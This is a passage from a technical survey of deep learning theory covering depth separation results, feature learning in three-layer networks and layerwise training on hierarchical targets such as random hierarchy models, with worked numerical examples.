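during the search. With m(0)² = 0.001, it is still only 0.01 after 90% of the search time, and then it shoots up. The search time is proportional to 1/a_p, so directions with large weights come first.

The sum of many such jumps looks smooth. If a_p is proportional to p^(−β) with β above ½, training finds the p-th direction at a time proportional to p^β. The directions not yet found contribute a loss of about p^(1−2β), so the loss falls as t^(−(2β−1)/β) until the student runs out of neurons. For β = 0.8 the exponent is −0.75, and ten times more training cuts the loss by a factor of about 5.6. This resembles the scaling laws of large models, whose loss falls smoothly with data and computation. Ren and colleagues confirmed the approximate slope by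 simulating gradient descent on the expected loss with d = 2,048 and 1,024 target directions.

### Training both layers with separate weights

Joint training is much harder to analyse when the output weights are free and the link function is unknown. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*, studied an infinitely wide network learning a single-index target. The output layer learns 1/ε times as fast as the hidden layer. As ε shrinks, training comes closer to refitting the output layer completely after each small change in the hidden weights.

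Let a be a neuron's output weight and s its overlap with θ, and let g_k and σ_k be the Hermite coefficients of the target and the activation. The loss is

½ Σ_k (g_k − σ_k · average of a s^k)²,

where the average runs over all neurons. To fit the constant part, the network only has to adjust the average of a. For the linear part it has to adjust the average of as, which requires neurons with nonzero overlap, and for the quadratic part the average of as².

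Gerbelot and Mourrat prove that training learns these parts in order, fitting the constant part by about time ε log(1/ε)/σ_0² and the linear part by about time √ε log(1/ε)/(4σ_1g_1). This confirms timescales that Berthier, Montanari and Zhou had derived non-rigorously. In one of their numerical examples, σ_0 = 0.4, σ_1 = 0.5 and g_1 = 2. With ε = 0.0001, the formulas give times of about 0.006 and 0.023.

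For the quadratic part, Gerbelot and Mourrat analyse only the beginning of learning. The earlier calculation ignored the constant and linear parts once the network had learned them. Gerbelot and Mourrat prove that these parts keep constraining the weights, because the network has to preserve both averages while it changes as². In their simulations, a small fraction of the neurons grew very large, and the rest rearranged to compensate. Ignoring the constant and linear parts made the quadratic part appear much too early.

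Their result assumes Gaussian inputs and positive Hermite coefficients. It also assumes access to the exact expected loss, so it gives no bound on the number of samples needed. The available bounds justify the infinite-width description over these timescales only if the width and the dimension grow exponentially in 1/ε.

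## What a second hidden layer makes easier

A two-layer network learns efficiently when the target depends on a few directions of the input. Some simple functions, such as max(1 − |x|, 0), lack this structure because they depend only on the length of x, and therefore on every coordinate equally. With two hidden layers, the first can build |x|² as a sum of d functions, one for each coordinate, and the second can apply a one-variable function to the result.

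### What extra layers can represent

Eldan and Shamir proved the first exponential gap between two-layer and three-layer networks in 2016. As Safran recounts in *Every Layer Counts* (2026), their target is roughly an oscillating function of |x|. A three-layer network of polynomial width approximates it, but a two-layer network needs width exponential in d to bring the error below a fixed constant, however large its weights are.

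In the same year Telgarsky proved a gap for much deeper networks, using a function on the interval from 0 to 1. The tent map

t(z) = 2σ(z) − 4σ(z − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and takes two ReLU neurons. Applying it 20 times in a row produces a zigzag with 2^20, or about a million, straight pieces from only 40 neurons. A network with one hidden layer of m neurons has at most m + 1 pieces on a line, so it needs about a million neurons to match. In the general theorem, as Zhao states it, a network with about L² layers and L² neurons computes the target exactly. Every ReLU network with at most L layers and 2^L neurons has an average absolute error of at least 1/32.

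For a decade after these results, nobody had an exponential separation between two fixed depths when the shallower network had three or more layers, until Safran proved one. For every k ≥ 2, he constructs a function that a ReLU network with k + 1 layers and width of order d⁴ computes exactly, while every k-layer network of width at most 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) has a squared error of at least 1/24. For d = 50 and k = 2, a width of about 6 million, ignoring constants, is enough for the deeper network, while the shallower one needs more than 10^13 to get its error below 1/24. The inputs in this theorem lie exponentially far from the origin. For k ≥ 4, proving the same result with inputs at a polynomial distance and the other regularity conditions unchanged would also prove new lower bounds for threshold circuits, a long-standing open problem in complexity theory.

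### Why this does not settle learning

These theorems all prove that good weights exist, but none of them analyzes gradient descent. There is reason to think that training fails in Telgarsky's case. A zigzag with a million pieces averages out to almost nothing against a slowly varying function, so the gradient carries almost no information about the zigzag. In *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, Safran and Lee (2021) describe a theorem of Malach and colleagues that if three-layer networks cannot approximate a target efficiently, gradient methods tend to fail on it with deeper networks too.

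Safran cites a result of Hsu and colleagues that, for inputs uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d, a two-layer network of polynomial width can approximate any function of bounded slope to any fixed accuracy. A separation therefore needs steeper targets, a less standard input distribution or an error that shrinks as d grows. If the separation is to apply to training, the target also can't be too steep for gradient descent to learn.

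### Finding a nonlinear feature first

Targets of the form g(p(x)) meet these demands. Here p, the nonlinear feature, is a polynomial of degree k in d variables, and g is a function of one variable. When g is a polynomial of degree q, as it often is, the target has degree kq, and a kernel method needs about d^(kq) examples.

Take 100-dimensional Gaussian inputs, g(z) = z³ and

p(x) = (x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + ... + x_99x_100)/√50.

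The target p(x)³ has degree 6 and depends on all 100 coordinates, so finding a few important directions does not help. Suppose the learner instead fits the best quadratic polynomial to the target. Since p is a scaled sum of 50 independent terms, it is nearly Gaussian. The linear part of z³ is 3z for a standard Gaussian z, so the best quadratic should be close to 3p(x), and an exact calculation gives 3.12p(x). A learner that can only fit quadratics therefore recovers p up to a constant factor, even though the labels are values of p³. Learning to map 3.12p to p³ is then a problem in one variable instead of 100.

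For general g, the multiple is the average slope E[g′(z)] over a standard Gaussian z. If g(z) = z² − 1, the average slope is zero and the quadratic fit recovers almost nothing. The method therefore needs g to have information exponent 1.

### One gradient step on the middle layer

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a training theorem for quadratic p. Their network is

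f(x) = (1/m_1) Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·h(x) + b_i), with h(x) = σ_2(Vx).

Training goes layer by layer:

1. Draw V at random and keep it fixed throughout. Set every w_i and b_i to zero and every a_i to +1 or −1 at random.
2. Take one large gradient step on the middle weights w_i, using n examples.
3. Redraw the biases b_i at random, and train only the output weights a_i, using n fresh examples and weight decay.

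All neurons in the second hidden layer start with w_i = 0, so step 2 moves them along the same vector, up to sign. Afterwards neuron i computes σ(±φ(x) + b_i), where φ(x) is proportional to the average of y_j K(x_j, x) over the training examples, and K measures how similar the first layer's outputs are for two inputs. Step 3 is then a convex problem of fitting a function of the single number φ(x) with ramps that start at random places.

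The kernel K makes φ close to a multiple of p. On inputs spread evenly over a sphere, averaging against K multiplies the degree-j part of the target by a factor of order d^(−j). A target g(p(x)) with quadratic p has no odd part, and its mean has been subtracted, so its lowest-degree part is degree 2. For d = 100, the degree-2 part shrinks by a factor of about 10^4 and the degree-4 part by about 10^8. φ is therefore almost purely quadratic and, by the argument above, nearly proportional to p.

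The same factor determines how many examples are needed. The signal in φ has size about d^(−2), while the random error of an average over n examples is about 1/√n, so the step needs n of order d⁴. Most of that error comes from the constant and linear parts of the activation σ_2. In a 2025 revision, Nichani and colleagues proved that if σ_2 has neither part, the error falls to about 1/(d√n) and n of order d² is enough. For d = 100, this reduces the number of examples from about 10^8 to about 10^4.

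For targets with bounded slope, the error bound contains a term of order d^(−1/6) that remains however much data is used, so the guarantee is strong only when d is very large. Ignoring constants, this term is 0.46 at d = 100 and 0.1 at d = 1,000,000, for a target whose mean square is at most 1.

### From quadratics to degree k

Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, had already reached d² examples by another route, and they also covered features of any fixed degree k. They train the first stage for many steps instead of one. Their network is

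h(x) = G(x) + Σ_i c_i σ(a_i G(x) + b_i), with G(x) = Σ_j u_j σ_1(v_j·x + s_j),

where σ_1 is a polynomial of degree k. The c_i start at zero, so at first the network is just G. Training the u_j alone fits the best polynomial of degree k to the target, which is nearly a multiple of p. Training the c_i alone then fits g. Each stage is a kernel method, since it trains one set of weights on fixed features. The combination is not, because the features of the second stage depend on the labels seen in the first.

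The number of examples is about d^k, the same as for learning p directly from its own values. For d = 100, k = 2 and q = 3, this gives 10^4 examples, against 10^12 for a kernel method, ignoring constants. Constants narrow the gap but don't close it, since 100 variables have 5,050 monomials of degree 2 and about 1.6 billion of degree 6. The theorem also requires more data for a smaller error. With d^(k+3α) examples, the squared error is of order d^(−α) up to logarithms, so a squared error near 0.1 at d = 100 corresponds to α = ½ and 10^7 examples.

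The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a target with mean zero, and a g whose average slope is not close to zero. It also restricts p:

- p is a sum of about d terms of comparable size, each depending on at most k directions of its own, and all these directions are orthogonal.
- Each term has pure degree k, so it is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree.

For k = 2, the conditions mean that p(x) = xᵀAx, where A has trace zero, squared entries that add up to ½ (which gives p a mean square of 1), and no eigenvalue larger than a constant times 1/√d. In the example above, all eigenvalues are about ±0.07. The product x_1x_2 fails the eigenvalue condition because its nonzero eigenvalues are ±0.5, but it depends on only two directions, so methods for two-layer networks apply. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the theorem extends to every p of pure degree k whose distribution is close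 to Gaussian.

They also ran an experiment without the layerwise schedule, training all the weights together, with a cubic p, g(z) = z³ and dimensions d from 16 to 40. The test error approached zero at roughly d³ examples, about 64,000 for d = 40, and the inner function G became almost perfectly correlated with p. The target had degree 9, and d⁹ is about 3 × 10^14 for d = 40.

The d^(kq) for kernels is a proved lower bound. The comparison with two-layer networks whose hidden weights are trained is weaker, because existing guarantees for them require far more examples on such targets but are only upper bounds on the number needed. Nor can one prove that these networks need exponential width, since a polynomial target of fixed degree has a two-layer representation of polynomial size. Nichani and colleagues conjecture that two-layer networks need many more examples when g is a polynomial.

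### Several features at once

If the target is g(p_1(x), ..., p_r(x)), the previous method can fail because the quadratic part of the target contains only one combination of the features. For g = p_1 + p_2 + (higher terms), the first stage finds only the sum p_1 + p_2, not the individual features. In *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks*, Fu, Nichani and colleagues (2024) therefore reverse the condition on g. They assume that its linear part nearly vanishes and its average matrix of second derivatives is well conditioned, so every feature contributes to the second-order part. An example is the sum of the squares of the p_i, minus its mean.

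The middle weights now start at small random values instead of zero. One gradient step multiplies each neuron's random start by the same matrix, built from the labels, which gives each neuron a different combination of the features. With r quadratic features and a polynomial g of degree p, the step needs about d⁴ examples, compared with d^(2p) for kernel methods. Because the relevant signal is the degree-4 part of the target, d⁴ is nearly the fewest examples a single step could need.

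Training can then reuse the features to learn a different g, refitting only the output weights on fresh data. In favourable cases this takes about r^p examples, whatever the input dimension. For r = 3 and p = 4 that is 81 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The theorem gives no useful bound at realistic sizes. One error term is r^(p+2)/d^(1/6). For r = 3 and p = 4, it drops below 1 only when d exceeds about 10^17. The first hidden layer also needs a width of about d⁶.

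In *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) let the number of features grow as d^ε. Counting the unknown coefficients suggests that learning takes d^(k+ε) examples. For 10 quadratic features in 100 dimensions, combined by another quadratic, this is 10^5 examples, compared with 10^8 for a kernel method. They replace gradient descent with matrices of label-weighted averages and conjecture that the leading eigenvectors of these matrices recover the features. For ε below 1/3, they prove that the averages are accurate along the true feature directions, and that the second stage works if the first has recovered the features exactly. In simulations with up to 140 dimensions and ε = ½, the error changed near the predicted d^2.5 examples.

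### Dimension that falls layer by layer

In the theorems so far, the first hidden layer keeps its random weights. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, train it too. Their target functions project the d-dimensional input x onto d^ε hidden directions, z = W*x, with ε between 0 and 1. A sum of one-variable polynomials of the z_i gives a single number h, and the label is g(h). Training the first layer reduces the dimension of the remaining problem from d to d^ε, and training the second reduces it to 1.

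Their main example is

f*(x) = tanh(d^(−1/4) Σ_i a_i P(z_i)), for i from 1 to √d,

where P is the sum of the second and third Hermite polynomials. For d = 10,000 there are 100 hidden directions. The matrix W* has 10^6 entries, so a learner needs about d^1.5 = 10^6 examples to find it. A cubic polynomial in 100 variables also has about 100³ = 10^6 coefficients, so the same data suffice to learn h. The last step, fitting tanh, is a problem in one variable.

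A two-layer network can find the 100 directions from the same data, but then has to fit the rest of the target as a polynomial in z. After the part of degree at most 3, the next part has degree 6, and fitting it takes about 100⁶ = 10¹² examples. A kernel method does not reduce the dimension. The table omits constants.

| Examples, d = 10,000 | Kernel method | Two-layer network | Three-layer network |
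|---|---|---|---|
| d^1.5 = 10^6 | Nothing | Part of degree 3 or less in z | Whole target |
| d² = 10^8 | Quadratic part | No further part | Whole target |
| d³ = 10^12 | Cubic part | Part of degree 6 in z | Whole target |

The kernel column rests on a theorem. The two-layer column comes from a heuristic count of unknowns, so it is not a lower bound.

Dandi and colleagues prove the three-layer result for a restricted version of these targets. If P has degree k, the first layer needs slightly more than d^(1+ε) examples, the second needs slightly more than d^(kε), and the output layer needs d raised to a tiny power. The algorithm trains the first layer for several steps on fresh batches, rescaling each neuron to length 1 after every step. It then takes one step on the second layer, with the gradient adjusted for correlations between the features. Without that adjustment, the step would need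 about d^(2kε) examples, which is d³ in the example.

The proof requires information exponent 1 for g and 2 for P, equal weights a_i, and a g whose Hermite coefficients of degrees 2 to k are all zero. The tanh example does not meet these conditions, because its weights are random and tanh has a nonzero third Hermite coefficient. Dandi and colleagues think the condition on the Hermite coefficients is an artefact of setting the weights equal, and expect a longer proof to remove it.

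For deeper targets, they prove only that if the earlier layers have recovered their features perfectly, one gradient step on the next layer recovers the next feature. They expect the full result to hold for deeper targets and for several final features, and they expect reusing batches to relax the condition on information exponents. In their simulations, ordinary joint training of all three layers did about as well as the layerwise schedule, and both began to learn near d^1.5 examples.

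### Targets that shallow networks cannot learn

A complete separation requires proving both that the deeper network learns the target and that no shallower one can. Safran and Lee proved the first complete separation, for the function that equals 1 if |x| ≤ λ and 0 otherwise, with λ between 1 and 2. Their deeper model passes a weighted sum of smooth random neurons through a ReLU capped at 1. Gradient descent trains only the weights in the sum, and reaches any desired error with a polynomial number of neurons, steps and examples.

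There are two proved lower bounds for two-layer networks. For certain heavy-tailed inputs, any two-layer network of less than exponential width has a squared error of at least a constant times 1/d⁴, however it is trained. For certain bounded inputs, even a constant error requires exponential width or exponentially large weights, so standard gradient descent on a two-layer network would take exponentially long. Training a three-layer network takes a polynomial but huge number of examples. Nichani and colleagues give a figure of d^36 or more, which is at least 10^36 for d = 10.

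*Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks* (Ren, Zhou and Ge, 2023) proves a separation for max(1 − |x|, 0) in which both hidden layers learn. The first part of the network averages |w| σ(w·x) over its neurons. If the directions of w are spread evenly, this average is a multiple of |x| by symmetry. The second part applies ReLU neurons to that one number. Random neurons are never spread perfectly evenly, and the deviation could grow exponentially during training. The proof rules this out by splitting the loss into two nearly independent terms and showing that training reduces both at once. One term is the error the network would have if the first part computed an exact multiple of |x|, and the other is the distance of the first part from such a multiple.

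Safran, Eldan and Shamir proved in 2019 that no two-layer network of polynomial width approximates this function to an error of order 1/d⁶ under a particular heavy-tailed input distribution. The positive result uses gradient flow with clipped gradients on the exact expected loss, so it does not bound the number of training examples needed.

Nichani and colleagues proved a separation without this full symmetry, for the target max(xᵀAx, 0) minus its mean. Their three-layer algorithm learns it from about d⁴ examples, up to the error floor of d^(−1/6). A two-layer network with squared error ε must have a width or a largest weight of at least

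C_1 exp(C_2 ε^(−1/2) log(dε)),

for constants C_1 and C_2 and any ε between a multiple of d^(−2) and a small constant. At the error floor this grows faster than any power of d, but slowly, because ε^(−1/2) is then d^(1/12), or about 3 for d = 1,000,000.

The residual network of Allen-Zhu and Li (2019) learns targets F(x) + αG(F(x)) up to an error floor. They prove that for some of these targets, every kernel method with the same number of examples has a much larger error. This lower bound applies to learners with fixed features and does not rule out that a two-layer network that learns its features could match the residual network. Wang and colleagues point out that their own targets g(p(x)) correspond to a constant α and that the error still vanishes as d grows, though only for Gaussian inputs.

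All these comparisons stop at three layers. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, studied deeper networks on inputs of d random signs, where d is a power of 2. Their target adds up the products of neighbouring pairs of signs (x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + ...), then of groups of four, and so on up to the product of all d. A network with about log₂ d layers can compute the products of each size by multiplying pairs of products half that size, and they prove that a layerwise training method finds these products efficiently.

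The lower bound holds at every fixed depth for networks with polynomial width, moderate weights and smooth activations such as tanh. Such a network is close to a polynomial whose degree grows only like a power of log d. At least a third of the target's mean square comes from products of √d or more signs, which no polynomial of degree below √d can capture, so the root-mean-square error stays above ¼. The theorem applies only when d is very large. Even for one hidden layer with every constant set to 1, the degree bound is (log d)^12, which falls below √d only when d exceeds about 10^49.

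## Training deep networks one layer at a time

Many of the three-layer proofs analyze training one layer, freezing it and then training the next. The same plan can work at any depth, because each stage only has to solve a one-layer problem whose inputs are the previous stage's outputs. One difficulty is that the labels describe only the final output, so they do not directly specify what the lower layers should compute. Another is that small errors in the lower layers could grow with every layer. To address the first difficulty, one theorem from 2026 assumes data in which the final label reveals the intermediate features, and another assumes that the learner also gets labels for the intermediate steps.

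### Three conditions for chaining

Ren and colleagues, in their work on random hierarchy models, call the approach shallow-to-deep chaining. They name three conditions under which it should work:

- Correlation: the label is correlated with low-level parts of the input, so the bottom layer can learn something before the layers above it have learned anything.
- Clean signal: when the bottom layer fits the label, it does not also try to imitate parts of the target that belong to higher layers. Later stages cannot undo such an error, because the bottom layer is by then frozen.
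- Identifiability: fitting the label forces the layer to compute features that later layers can use. These need not be the true intermediate features, as long as a simple transformation recovers them.

The conditions are informal, and Ren and colleagues claim only that they are sufficient. A target on random signs shows how they work:

f(x) = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_1x_2x_3x_4.

Suppose the bottom layer can only add up products of two signs. Its best fit is x_1x_2 + x_3x_4, because x_1x_2x_3x_4 is uncorrelated with every product of two signs. Once the layer outputs u = x_1x_2 and v = x_3x_4, these are again independent random signs, and the remaining term is uv, another product of two signs. If the target were x_1x_2x_3x_4 alone, no pair would be correlated with it and the bottom layer would learn nothing. Without such correlations, hierarchical functions can be hard to learn even for deep networks.

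Ren and colleagues note that a notion related to the correlation condition appeared in *The Computational Advantage of Depth* as the "compositional information exponent". They also cite earlier work, including Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (2019).

### A label that grows into a sequence

Their main application is the random hierarchy model, which *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a simplified version of the nested structure of images and language. Each example starts from a label at the root of a tree. A rewriting rule replaces the label with s symbols, further rules replace each of those with s symbols, and after L rounds the sequence has d = s^L symbols. The learner receives only the final sequence and the label.

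Each symbol has m rules, and the model picks one of them at random. The rules differ between levels but are the same at every position within a level. Ren and colleagues assume V symbols at every level and only one possible parent for every block of s sibling symbols, called a patch. Patches with the same parent are synonyms.

With m = 4, s = 2, L = 4 and V = 4, the sequence has 16 symbols, and 14 hidden symbols lie between it and the label. Each level has 4 × 4 = 16 rules and 4² = 16 possible pairs of symbols, so every pair has exactly one parent. Each of the 4^16 possible sequences therefore has exactly one label.

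The label depends on all 16 symbols, and changing just one can change the label. A learner therefore cannot rely on smoothness or on a few important directions.

### How the label reveals the parents

The label influences a patch only through the patch's parent. Once the parent is known, the choice among its m rules is random and carries no further information about the label. Hence

P(label | patch) = P(label | parent of the patch),

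and synonyms have identical label probabilities. A layer that estimates these probabilities gives synonyms the same output without ever seeing a parent.

This helps only if patches with different parents have different label probabilities. Suppose the four rules for label 1 produce the pairs ab, ac, bd and ca. Each symbol comes first in 4 of the 16 pairs, and two of the four that start with a belong to label 1. If the first symbol below the root is a, label 1 therefore has probability ½, compared with ¼ when neither symbol is known.

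Some rules give no such signal. Suppose there are two labels and two symbols, and one label produces aa or bb while the other produces ab or ba. This rule is a parity, so the first symbol alone gives no information about the label. With only a few symbols, random rules can have a similar problem by chance, so the theorem assumes a minimum distance between the label probabilities of patches with different parents.

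The signal also weakens towards the bottom of the tree. For random rules with m = V = 4, the average squared distance between the label probabilities of two such patches is 2 just below the root. It then falls by a factor of 5 per level, to 0.4, 0.08 and 0.016. For large m and V the factor is about m. Ren and colleagues prove that when m and V grow like log d, every squared distance at level l is above (20m)^−(l−1) with high probability over the random rules.

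### One ridge regression per level

The network has one layer for each level of the tree and applies the same weights to every patch. Training starts at the bottom. At each level, the algorithm draws fresh examples and minimizes

½ · average of |e − Wx|² + (λ/2)|W|²,

where x represents the first patch at that level, e is the label written as a vector with a single 1, and W is the layer's weight matrix. This is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The first patch is enough because the rules are the same at every position.

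If different patches have orthogonal vectors of length 1, the solution satisfies

Wx = p/(p + λ) · q,

where p is the share of training examples with this first patch and q lists the label frequencies among them. In the example p is about 1/16, and the algorithm sets λ to 1/(Vm) = 1/16, so the output is about half of q. The network then divides the output by the sum of its entries, which recovers q.

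Applying this layer to all eight pairs turns the 16 symbols into eight vectors, each representing a hidden parent. The next layers reduce these to four, then two, then one, which gives the label.

From the second stage on, the inputs are noisy because synonyms get slightly different estimates. The noise depends only on symbols further down the tree and is independent of the label given the patch, so a layer cannot use it to predict the label.

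### Keeping errors from compounding

The formula for Wx needs nearly orthogonal patch vectors, which the layer below does not supply. In the example, two neighbouring outputs together have eight coordinates, and 16 different pairs cannot all be orthogonal in eight dimensions. The network therefore first converts each pair of outputs, written as one vector h, into random Fourier features. These are the values cos(ω·h) and sin(ω·h) for many fixed random vectors ω, whose entries are Gaussian with variance 1/σ². After scaling, the inner product of two feature vectors is close to

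exp(−|h − h′|²/(2σ²)).

With σ = 0.04, the features of two different patches at a distance of 0.126 have an inner product of about 0.007, so they are almost orthogonal. The features of two noisy versions of the same patch at a distance of 0.004 have an inner product of 0.995, so they are almost identical. The features act like a lookup table that is robust to small errors. Ren and colleagues conjecture that other random features with enough high-frequency content would also work.

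This tolerance stops errors from growing. A layer's error has to be small only relative to the distance between its own clusters of synonyms, and this condition depends on the accuracy required one level up only through the square root of a logarithm. In the example, lowering the allowed error at one level from 0.1 to 0.001 tightens the requirement on the level below by a factor of only about 1.4.

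The squared distance at level l is about m^−l, so that level needs about m^l examples, ignoring smaller factors. The four levels need about 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples, so the bottom level uses about three quarters of the total.

### 256 examples or four billion

The theorem guarantees that layerwise gradient descent learns the labels from about m^L examples, up to lower-order factors. The width and the number of gradient steps are polynomial in m^L and the other parameters. If m, V and s are about log d and L is about log d/log log d, then as d grows, m^L is a fixed power of d and the lower-order factors grow more slowly than any power of d, so they become negligible relative to m^L.

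In the example, m^L is 256, but the explicit bound also contains the factor V²m²sL = 2,048, so it comes to about 520,000 examples even if all constants and logarithms are 1.

A rough estimate gives a number in between. Label frequencies estimated from n examples have a squared error of about 1/n, so resolving a squared distance of 0.016 at the bottom level takes about 60 examples of each of the 16 patches, or about 1,000 in all. In experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues, deep networks reached a test error below a tenth of chance level at about n_c m^L examples, where n_c is the number of labels. For four labels that is 1,024, close to the estimate.

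The conjectured requirement for shallow networks is m^(s^L), which in this example is 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, the number of possible inputs. The support for this conjecture is heuristic and empirical. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained two-layer networks on trees with L = s = 2, the number of examples needed to bring the test error down to 70% of chance level grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs. Ren and colleagues prove only that the deep network succeeds, so a better shallow learner remains possible.

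The deep network also has the advantage of an architecture that matches the tree, with the correct patch length s and number of levels L and with weights shared between positions. Ren and colleagues leave open whether the proof extends to an unknown tree. In the experiments, though, deep fully connected networks, which have no built-in tree, needed about as many examples as convolutional ones.

Some shallow methods provably fail on an earlier tree model. Mossel (2016), in *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models*, borrowed a model of evolution in which every node of a tree holds a string of letters. Each child copies each letter from its parent with probability λ and otherwise draws a random one. A label applies to a node and all its descendants. The learner sees the strings at all the leaves but the labels of only some, and must label the rest.

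Mossel's efficient algorithm reconstructs the tree from the strings, then spreads the known labels along it. With b children per node, it works if bλ² > 1, or if bλ > 1 and the alphabet is large enough. Mossel calls an algorithm shallow if it reduces the labelled data to counts of letters, or of small groups of letters, for each label. When bλ² < 1, shallow algorithms do barely better than guessing on some instances. For example, if b = 2 and λ = 0.6, then bλ = 1.2 and bλ² = 0.72, so with a large enough alphabet the tree algorithm works on instances where shallow ones fail. Mossel does not analyse gradient descent on a network, and his limits apply to algorithms that use the labelled data in this restricted way, not to shallow networks in general.

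### Labels that build on simpler labels

Daniely does not require the final label to reveal the lower levels. Each example comes with n labels, each +1 or −1, such as "contains a curved line", "contains a wheel" and "contains a car". The labels form an unknown hierarchy with r levels. Labels at the lowest level are simple functions of the input, and labels at each higher level are simple functions of labels from the level below.

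"Simple" means a polynomial threshold function. A function f with values ±1 belongs to this class if some polynomial p of degree at most K satisfies

p(x) f(x) ≥ 1 for every input x,

and the sum of the squares of its coefficients is at most M². If a car label required both a wheel and a window, the polynomial z_1 + z_2 − 1 would work. It equals 1 when both labels are +1, and −1 or −3 otherwise. Every function of K binary labels fits the definition with M = 1.

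The network is residual, meaning that each layer adds a correction to its input:

h → h + W_2 σ(W_1 h + b).

W_1 and b keep their random values. W_2 starts at zero, so an untrained layer passes its input on unchanged. The algorithm trains W_2 one layer at a time. Because the untrained layers above don't change their input, each stage fits a linear classifier for every label, using random features of the previous stage's predictions.

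The first trained layer gets the signs of the lowest-level labels right. The next level is a simple function of these signs, but not necessarily of the predictions themselves, which may be 0.2 instead of 1. Daniely shows that further layers fix this by sharpening the predictions. A layer can approximate the polynomial 1.5z − 0.5z³, which moves every value strictly between 0 and 1 closer to 1. Starting from 0.2, six applications give 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.995. Once all labels at one level are sharp enough, the next layer can learn the level above.

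For fixed K and every input distribution, the theorem guarantees any desired error with a network size, running time and number of examples that are polynomial in n, d, M and 1/ε. The algorithm is given bounds on r, K and M, but not which labels depend on which.

The polynomials are very large. If each label depends on two simpler ones and there are a million examples, the theorem requires about 4,600 layers per level of the hierarchy, far more than one would expect from the six steps above. The width bound contains a factor of 256^8, or about 2 × 10^19. The proof bounds the test error by counting trained weights, so it needs more examples than weights. In the theorems for wide networks, by contrast, sample complexity barely depends on width. Daniely says the bounds are probably far from optimal.

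The theorem's main achievement is that it covers deep targets. According to Daniely, earlier proofs of learning covered only targets that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute. In this theorem, any circuit of polynomial size can be part of a learnable hierarchy, even if it needs polynomial depth, because every gate's output can be a label. This doesn't contradict the cryptographic hardness of learning, because the learner is given far more than the circuit's final output.

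### A teacher who reveals parts of a circuit

Nobody labels every intermediate step of human reasoning, so Daniely also considers a "brain dump" model, in which the teacher provides less. He treats the teacher's brain as a circuit with r layers of d gates, where each gate depends on K gates in the previous layer. If the circuit computed a cryptographic function, learning it from its final output alone would probably be infeasible.

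Each extra label from the teacher is the majority vote of k randomly chosen gates in one layer, not the value of an individual gate. Here k is odd, and some of the votes are randomly reversed. Daniely proves that if there are enough such labels for every layer, they form a learnable hierarchy with high probability.

The reason is that many votes together determine each gate. A majority of three agrees with each of its gates (after any reversal) about 75% of the time, so averaging all the votes that include a given gate recovers its value. A majority vote in the next layer is a threshold function of these gates, and therefore also of the votes.

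The number of labels per layer must exceed about k²d log N, where N is the number of possible inputs. For k = 3, d = 100 and N = 2^100, that is about 62,000 labels per layer before constants and further logarithmic factors. Daniely suggests that the internet has supplied a comparable number of labels, since people have described images and ideas at every level of detail. The theorem does not establish this, and he lists checking real data for such hierarchies as future work.

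### What each learner knows about the intermediate steps

The two theorems differ most in what the learner receives.

| | Ren and colleagues | Daniely |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per example | One, at the root of the tree | All n labels, at every level |
| Known structure | Patch length and number of levels | Bounds on r, K and M |
| Left to discover | The rules and the synonyms | Which labels depend on which, and how |
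| Inputs | Generated by the tree | Any distribution |
| Trained layers | One per level | Many per level |

Intermediate labels make learning much easier because they give each layer a clean signal almost automatically. If the learner in the tree example could see the 14 hidden symbols, it could read off the rules. Seeing all 16 top-level rules takes about 54 examples on average, and each example shows several rules at every lower level. Without the hidden symbols, the learner has to infer synonyms from small differences in label frequencies, so Ren and colleagues need conditions on the rules.

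The result requires every example to carry all its labels, which Daniely describes as extremely strong supervision. In practice, a picture of a dog might come with the label "dog" but not "animal". He says it is straightforward to show that hierarchical models remain efficiently learnable from one positive label per example. It is an open problem whether gradient-based training of a neural network can learn them from such labels.

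### What gradient descent contributes

Every stage in both proofs is convex, so gradient descent is expected to succeed on each one. Ren and colleagues note that one could equally well compute the ridge regression solution directly. In the tree example, their bound requires about 200 gradient steps per level to reach an error of 0.01. The random features stay fixed, and only the linear map after them changes.

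Each stage on its own is therefore a fixed-feature method, but the whole procedure is not. The same is true of the two-stage method of Wang and colleagues. Like other layerwise results, the two theorems do not cover ordinary joint training. Daniely's training also uses a non-standard loss, which is infinite when the prediction times the label is below 0 or above 1.

Experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that ordinary training finds similar features on random hierarchy models. They trained all layers together and measured how much a hidden layer's output changed when they replaced patches with synonyms. From the second layer on, the output became insensitive to these replacements at about the same number of examples at which the test error fell. As the training set grew, insensitivity to synonyms appeared at all levels of the tree together. In the near-initialization regime, where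 the features stay almost fixed, even deep networks whose architecture matched the tree needed exponentially many examples.

Daniely expects joint training to be better than layerwise training. If the purpose of a lower layer is to supply features, there is little point in using data to perfect its predictions before training the next layer. Layerwise training can also fail outright when the signal to the lower layers isn't clean, as in an example from Allen-Zhu and Li's work on backward feature correction.

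## Training all layers of a deep network together

Layerwise proofs freeze each layer before the next one starts to learn. Ordinary training changes every layer at once, which is much harder to analyse. Take a network with L hidden layers, h_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1)), where h_0 = x and the output is f(x) = a·h_L. For half the squared error on one example, the gradient for layer ℓ is

(f(x) − y) · b_ℓ h_(ℓ−1)ᵀ,

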